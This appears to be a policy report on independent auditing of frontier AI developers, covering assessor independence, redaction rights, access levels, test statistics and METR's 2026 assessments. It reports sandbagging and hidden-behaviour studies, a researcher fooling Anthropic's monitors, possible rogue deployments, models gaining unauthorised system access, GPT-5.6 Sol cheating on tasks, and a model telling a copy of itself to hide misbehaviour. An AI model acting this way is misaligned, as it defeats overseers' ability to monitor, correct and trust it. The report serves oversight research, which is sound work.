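In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to offer every assessor money or free use of its models, and never to make this compensation depend on the results. Offering compensation lets a company also choose assessors without rich donors, and keeping it independent of the results stops the company from buying a particular answer. But a paid assessor may still soften a report to win the next contract.

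METR avoids this by relying on donations. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it model access and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than one assessment. Transluce is also taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing equipment and temporary workspace.

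Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR gets no money from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission to examine internal systems. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that, under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from the work.

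METR's record since then partly answers this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please its host would have left out the second point. But the disagreement had little effect on Anthropic, and nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR's findings threatened the release of a valuable model.

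An assessor that relies on donations can be criticised for its donors or associates. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A commercial firm avoids that criticism but has other interests. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

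Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Companies could pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose and pay the assessor. The Indian state of Gujarat tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors. A company could then no longer reward a friendly assessor, but someone would have to run the fund, and the company would have to let in assessors it had not chosen.

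### Few assessors and many possible employers

An assessor's staff may hope to work for the company they are examining, which pays far more than a non-profit can. A contract can require them to disclose any job discussions with the company and to wait before joining it. OpenAI's protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Long waiting periods protect independence but make the work less attractive to experts, who are already scarce.

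A company may also want to buy the assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. In OpenAI's pilot, Goodfire will look for problems in training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It could make the models safer, but an outsider should not treat it as an independent check on the company.

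Independent assessors are scarce, which gives them leverage when agreeing terms. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company would struggle to replace it if they fell out. But METR has few other companies to work with, which weakens its position, and any blind spot in its methods could leave the same fault undetected at both. Each company also has to trust METR with secrets that would be valuable to the other, so a contract may need to keep the two assessment teams and their data apart.

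### Confidentiality and the right to publish

The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 gave the company a great deal of control over what assessors could disclose. One let assessors use their results in research and academic publications only after OpenAI had reviewed the text and approved it in writing. It also treated anything an assessor discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential, and a model counted as unreleased if it was still unreleased on the date the assessor wanted to publish. An assessor who found a serious danger in a model that OpenAI then shelved would therefore need permission to tell anyone.

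Another extract made the contract's own terms confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not tell readers about the restrictions unless OpenAI agreed. A third was looser and let researchers publish results from publicly available versions in noncommercial work. OpenAI defended its reviews as a way to protect confidential information and check facts. Assessors including METR and Apollo Research did publish reports after these reviews, but outsiders can't tell how many other reports, if any, OpenAI refused to approve.

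Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic can require redactions but can't stop METR from publishing a report. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biological risk specialist SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's new pilots also let assessors control their own reports, with some large exceptions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about these internal models, which it knows least about.

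Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. A rule like this protects the report from gossip and misunderstanding. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact, although Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

### Why companies redact and delay reports

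Anthropic cites misuse and commercial secrecy, the usual reasons, for not publishing everything an evaluator sees. The contract can list the grounds for redaction or allow the company to remove anything non-public. A list restrains the company, but its lawyers have to foresee every secret that might need protection. The broader right hardly limits the company, because almost everything an assessor learns inside it is non-public. Anthropic described its redactions as narrow when it announced the arrangement with METR in October. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that the company had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

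Apollo Research's terms prohibit OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence. A contract could also require that the unredacted report be sent to a regulator, which would have no commercial reason to hide unfavourable findings.

The best reason to delay publication is to give a company time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm. It separates security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit and developers can fix, from faults in a model's behaviour. A delay is easier to justify for security vulnerabilities. If a model tends to flatter or deceive its users, they may be better off knowing at once. Any clause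 that allows a delay needs to limit how long it can last, because a company could otherwise postpone a report until its model is obsolete.

### How to tell what a report leaves out

A reader who wants to know how far to trust a published assessment can look for answers to four questions:

- What was the company allowed to remove?
- Did it remove anything?
- Did the assessor's conclusions depend on the missing material?
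- What did the assessor ask to see and not get?

METR answers the first three questions in a redaction summary at the top of its reports. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR said it knew of no other redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The redaction summary in its November report on Anthropic warns that there was such information, and a table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

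The description can also show how much more the assessor saw than the public did. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can't check that material, but they know it exists. If a report includes no statement about redactions, readers can't tell whether the company removed nothing or barred the assessor from disclosing the removals.

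A clear account of what a report leaves out is no substitute for the missing evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public should not have to rely on an assessor's private judgement, because researchers do not yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. For example, much of the evidence redacted from METR's November report had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Other scientists might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it.

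### When the two sides disagree

Most disputes will concern access and redactions, so the contract should say who hears them and how quickly. Transluce, for example, must first take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This process is quick and keeps secrets inside the organisation, but everyone who decides belongs to the company or its parent foundation. An outside arbitrator would be more neutral but would need security clearance from the company and enough technical knowledge to judge what a redaction conceals.

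If an assessor and a developer disagree about the findings, both can publish their views. In May 2026, METR released its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the updated version, readers would not have known which problems it had first found.

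Standard terms would spare each assessor from negotiating these points alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

### Ending the agreement

Neither the contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 nor the terms that Transluce has published include a clause on ending the agreement early. Such a clause matters most when an assessor is about to report something damaging, because a company that can end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason, can threaten to do so.

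A fixed term with no early exit would protect the assessor best, but a company needs some way to remove a person who leaks secrets or breaks security rules. The contract could let the company suspend that person at once, but require it to give notice and written reasons before ending the whole assessment. If the assessment ended early, the assessor would have to keep the right to publish what it had already found and to tell the public that the work had stopped.

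The assessor also needs a contract that lets it resign and explain why publicly. If a company withholds so much information that the assessor can't reach a conclusion, staying makes the company look more open than it is. Even if the assessor has little other power over the company, the prospect of a public explanation gives the company a reason to avoid a resignation.

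## What each kind of access can verify

An assessor negotiating access must first decide what to verify. A week of prompting a model might refute a company's claim about its safeguards, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether someone could steal the model. Outsiders mostly want to check five claims: the model lacks a particular dangerous capability, the safeguards stop misuse, the model the public uses is the one the testers examined, the weights are secure, and the company followed its own framework.

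The table starts with queries (sending prompts and reading the answers), and each later row shows what another kind of access adds. Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

| Access | The model cannot do X | The safeguards stop misuse | The tested model is the deployed one | The weights are secure | The company followed its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
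| Queries alone | Can prove the claim false, but only weakly support it | Can find a way past them, but not rule out others | Can catch a crude substitution | Almost nothing | Whether a promised safeguard seems to be working |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model refused or didn't know | Why a trick worked | Little | Nothing | Little |
| Version without safeguards | What the model knows when it answers freely | How much depends on the safeguards | Little | How dangerous a stolen copy would be | Whether the company's danger rating is plausible |
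| Weights | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability | Whether further training removes them | An exact identity to compare | Nothing about who can copy them | Whether the company assessed this version |
| Documents | The company's own test results and training data | Known weaknesses and error rates | Records of changes before and after release | Access lists, security tests, past breaches | Risk assessments, approvals and dates |
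| Staff interviews | Tests that the company rushed or dropped | Exceptions for certain customers | Late changes missing from the records | Habits that break the written rules | How people really made the decision |
| Site visits | Material too sensitive to leave the building | The same | Which machines run which model | Locks, equipment and physical access | Original records |

When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, reasoning traces help an assessor tell whether it refused or lacked the ability. Access to a version without safeguards is even more useful, because that version seldom refuses. If it also fails, the model probably lacks the ability, unless the testers prompted it badly or it is deliberately underperforming.

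### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different kinds of access expose it. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

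The second team spent 160 person-hours querying the models and examining their internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct answer brought the sandbaggers up to full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. The team still misjudged three of the five, however. The extra training also improved some honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

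This is a good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune. If fine-tuning brings out a model's full ability, an assessor can measure that ability without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. But the researchers had built a simple password into these models, and it might be harder to bring out the full ability of a model that learned on its own when to underperform.

Deeper access doesn't always lead to better findings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58% when it could also have the model continue plain text, suggested by another model, outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity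 all gave success rates below 58%, and with one of them the rate fell to 22.3%.

The agent sometimes ignored a tool or failed to separate useful evidence from noise. A human expert might get more out of the same tools. Still, an assessor with only a few weeks may gain more from flexible ways of prompting a model than from access to its internals.

### Claims about the company

Testing the model is least useful for the last two claims. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a company may have had its weights stolen without noticing. An assessor has to find out who can access the weights, what happened when security specialists tried to break in, and whether staff follow the written rules. Testing a version without safeguards only helps estimate how much damage a theft could do.

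Records of computing power can help verify both claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare the computing power a company has with the uses it reports. A gap could mean that the company doesn't understand its own activities, or that it trained a model it hasn't disclosed. This accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to accept the company's figures without checking them.

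An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework needs evidence such as the release checklist, the test results and the record of who approved the release and when. Outsiders lacked this evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor can also repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it reported only favourable results. Interviews matter because people may have already made the decision for reasons that a tidy record leaves out.

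### An access scale for the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

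Access to a model can be divided into three types. Black-box access lets evaluators query the model, including versions without safeguards. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all of the model's internal activity.

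The scale combines these types with information and time to make three access levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access with reasoning traces, filters that evaluators can switch off, and basic information about training and safeguards. Evaluators get at least 20 working days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests, with the same minimum time.
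- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and takes more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a model much more capable than the last, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies now. Other readers of the code might set the minimum higher or lower, but even AL1 would improve on some past tests, such as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when outside evaluators had only about a week with the model.

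More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Evaluators who can only query the model would struggle to find one, even if they also had all the training data.

The scale applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Even AL3 includes little information about how well a company protects its model weights, and no staff interviews.

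### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade the whole audit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover the company as well as its models. An audit with only three days of white-box access would not reach a high level.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning traces, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
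| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
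| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing methods. If serious investment began soon, they said, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They give only rough cost estimates.

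The lower and higher levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the samples are typical. A ministry buying an AI service might reasonably accept AAL-2, but a government that suspects a company of secretly training a prohibited model could not, because AAL-2 isn't designed to detect secret training.

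### How much a clean test result proves

Even with perfect access, testers can try a model only a limited number of times. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each use, where a failure might be a dangerous answer that gets past the safeguards. If the trials are independent, the chance that the model passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

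(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this kind of bound to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean about 100,000 failures a day. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million, which would still allow ten failures a day. At one minute per answer, checking them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

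The count also depends on what the testers treat as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures at scale using three definitions, the narrowest of which counts only harmful answers. An assessor who chooses the definition after seeing the answers can make the same model look safe or dangerous.

For rare harms, a clean test result hardly distinguishes a better model from a worse one. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 59% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance. The same test is quite informative for common harms, since a model that fails on 1% of uses would pass only about once in 200 attempts.

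Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Kaur describes a hypothetical team that gets past the safeguards of a dangerous model 90% of the time and those of an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400, all with clean results, to distinguish the two failure rates in the previous paragraph equally well. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an assessor would have to measure a team's success on models with known faults before relying on such figures.

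### Why real trials break the formula

The formula assumes that each trial is independent, but test prompts are often variations on one another. If 300 prompts consist of ten questions, each phrased in 30 ways, and the model treats every version of a question alike, the testers effectively have ten trials. The bound is then about 26% instead of 1%. Repeating a prompt can show how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't test new kinds of request. The steps of one long task aren't independent trials either, because an early mistake affects later steps.

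The trials must also represent how people will use the model. Attackers keep searching until they find a prompt that works, and then they can share it. A model might fail on one prompt in a billion from ordinary users but on every prompt from someone who has found the right trick. Its average failure rate would do little to predict what that person could do.

A third problem is that behaviour may change after the test, because the model recognised it was being tested or someone interferes with it later. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a better statistical test can't solve this problem by itself. If an attacker leaves a system alone until it passes, the assessor sees exactly what a safe system would produce. Only continued monitoring or limits on later interference can then reduce the risk.

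### Checking that the public gets the tested model

A company could have one model tested and release another, or change the model soon after testing ends. The check that takes the fewest resources is to compare the two versions' answers statistically. If someone repeatedly asks a model to pick a random number, letter or colour, it will choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model.

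Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such patterns in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to check resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models and can profit by substituting cheaper ones. Their test needs 250 requests spread over five questions, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. It detected most full substitutions among 16 models. The problem is real, since an earlier audit cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the reference weights.

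To check that a company is still serving the model that was tested, an assessor needs a trusted record of how that model answered. The assessor also has to send its requests from accounts the company won't recognise, or the company could send those requests to the tested model and everyone else's to another. A swap is harder to detect if it affects only a small share of users. Harmless changes can cause false alarms, because new instructions or settings alter the answers even if the weights stay the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore treats a service as honest if its answers fit any legitimate way of running the model, instead of comparing them with a single reference.

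Compressed versions of a model, which are cheaper to run, can be almost impossible to tell from the original by their output text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to distinguish the two, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Log-probabilities offer stronger evidence, but some companies don't provide them.

### Signed records and sealed hardware

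Signed records could identify the model exactly. The assessor can store the test results with a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The company can show that the public is getting the same model by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that measures what it is running and signs the result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that publishes the signed results in a public log, where users can check that they are using the audited model.

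The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors and produced about two tokens (words or word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Newer hardware is much faster. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's B200 chips by 1% to 3% with careful configuration and by 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that has an interest in reporting a low figure.

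The signatures are still not reliable enough to catch a company determined to cheat. Large models run on many chips, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers of a newer Nvidia system could not yet verify the software that connects its chips. Researchers also broke the protection with an attack called TEE.fail, using a device that SecurityWeek reports costs under $1,000 to build. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which may reassure a customer who trusts the data centre's owner. But an AI company that owns the machines could use the attack to forge the evidence used to check it.

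A matching hash for the weights also doesn't show whether the instructions and software around the model have changed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes recording hashes of these too. An auditor of a chatbot would want hashes of its filters, because a company could weaken them without changing the weights.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way, one token at a time, would take about 18 days.

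Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on much smaller models, and a vendor's system that handles 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters. If the vendor's speed holds up in wider use, proofs could soon be practical for models of that size.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that proves less of the calculation. It discloses the values along a path through the network. On a model with seven billion parameters, it took a few milliseconds instead of 388 seconds, but the proof was about 19 times larger.

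Assessors today will probably have to rely on statistical comparison, supported by the company's records of changes. Brundage and colleagues include such comparisons at AAL-2 and leave hardware verification to AAL-4.

### The security cost of deep access

Companies object that giving more outsiders deep access makes it more likely that their secrets will be leaked or stolen. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Theft of the model's weights would be the worst case because the company can't get them back.

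Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do a lot without holding a copy of the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations on them remotely. It can log everything they do, limit each person to the material they need and close their accounts automatically when the work ends. Evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the company.

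Companies in other industries already share secrets in similar ways. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where a "clean team" examines confidential information in a secure room and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could also give different parts of its system to different auditors, so that none could leak everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using sealed hardware to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

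These precautions weaken the objection, but they take up staff time that the company may need elsewhere. They can also weaken the assessment. A company that hosts the tests on its own machines may be able to see the questions, so Brundage and colleagues want secure rooms and servers that keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. A reading room protects documents well, but an evaluator who can't take notes away or run software on the data will find fewer errors.

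The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check whether a company followed its release procedure, an auditor needs records and interviews but no access to the weights. An auditor looking for a hidden ability may need to fine-tune the model, which the company can allow on its own servers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. A company that cites security would have to offer a safer way to examine the same evidence or accept a less favourable conclusion.

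## An assessment in practice, and how test results mislead

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. The previous autumn, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had set out to produce the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessment of near-term risk from losing control of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The findings describe the AI agents used inside those companies between 16 February and 16 March.

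### What METR asked and what the companies provided

METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well one would survive different levels of security and monitoring. It grouped the evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

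The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models at release, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's raw reasoning, along with non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR also used a questionnaire in the pilot, and used it again in June, when OpenAI updated its answers on the key claims for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking every company the same questions makes it easier to notice a change or a gap, but the answers are still the company's own account.

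METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

### What METR tested and what it took on trust

METR's evidence was strongest on means, because it could test the models itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), two other benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgement or predicting what an opponent would do,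 all of which a rogue deployment would probably need in order to last.

METR relied more on the companies for evidence of motive. It collected incidents in which agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions or hidden what they had done, drawing on public documents such as system cards, its own tests and private reports by the companies. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

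METR could not count incidents that the companies had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work, but had overlooked another set. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found that set and a fourth case in it, from January. Anthropic could not have told METR about this case during the pilot, although it happened only weeks before the assessment window opened. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

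On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning would probably work. It checked part of this itself by testing models on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But it had to take the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the models to make their reasoning look readable. With such training, the reasoning might read clearly but not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

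METR also depended on the companies for descriptions of their monitoring systems, except at Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent several weeks testing the monitors from inside. That was a separate project proposed by an Anthropic employee. Acting as a hostile model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes in the same way. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. It had no equivalent test of the monitors at Google, Meta or OpenAI.

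This part of the assessment may no longer hold. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### A small deployment that would not last

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

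The word "plausibly" makes METR's claim fairly weak. METR did not find a rogue deployment or estimate the probability of one. The limit on how long a deployment could last is more useful to a government because it also limits the damage, but it assumes that the company notices something wrong and investigates. The finding describes agents that companies were using in late winter. The report appeared nine weeks after the window closed, and by then METR's own forecast implied that the limit was loosening.

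### How much the companies controlled

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. But METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and gives several reasons.

Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any company could leave the pilot without the public finding out. This probably made it easier to persuade nervous companies to join an exercise that nobody had tried before. It also means readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and the companies with the worst results would have had the most reason to do so.

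Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR also restrained itself, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a loss. A ministry choosing between four suppliers, for example, would want to know which had the weakest monitoring.

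### Measuring a time horizon

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its software for programming agents.

METR had planned to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. METR gives the model many software tasks of different lengths, records which ones it completes and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

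1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with an 11-hour horizon has a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and a model with a 270-hour horizon has an 87% chance.

A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends mainly on its results on the longest ones. If those results are doubtful, the estimate is too.

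### Three results from the same test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task prohibits, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

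| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting them as successes credits it with programming work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding them could also overestimate the model if it cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise finish.

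METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so another assessor might have got different results from the same model.

METR reported that none of its three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

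### Why visible faults reassured METR

METR mainly assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities, but it also noted faults in the model's behaviour besides the cheating. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide its faults.

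A company that catches clumsy deception may still miss skilful deception, so the incidents are only modest evidence that worse ones would come to light. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a model with few visible faults could be either safer or better at hiding them. METR accepts that a test before release cannot settle which it is, and says that assessors need deep access to a company's internal systems, like the access one METR researcher had already had at Anthropic.

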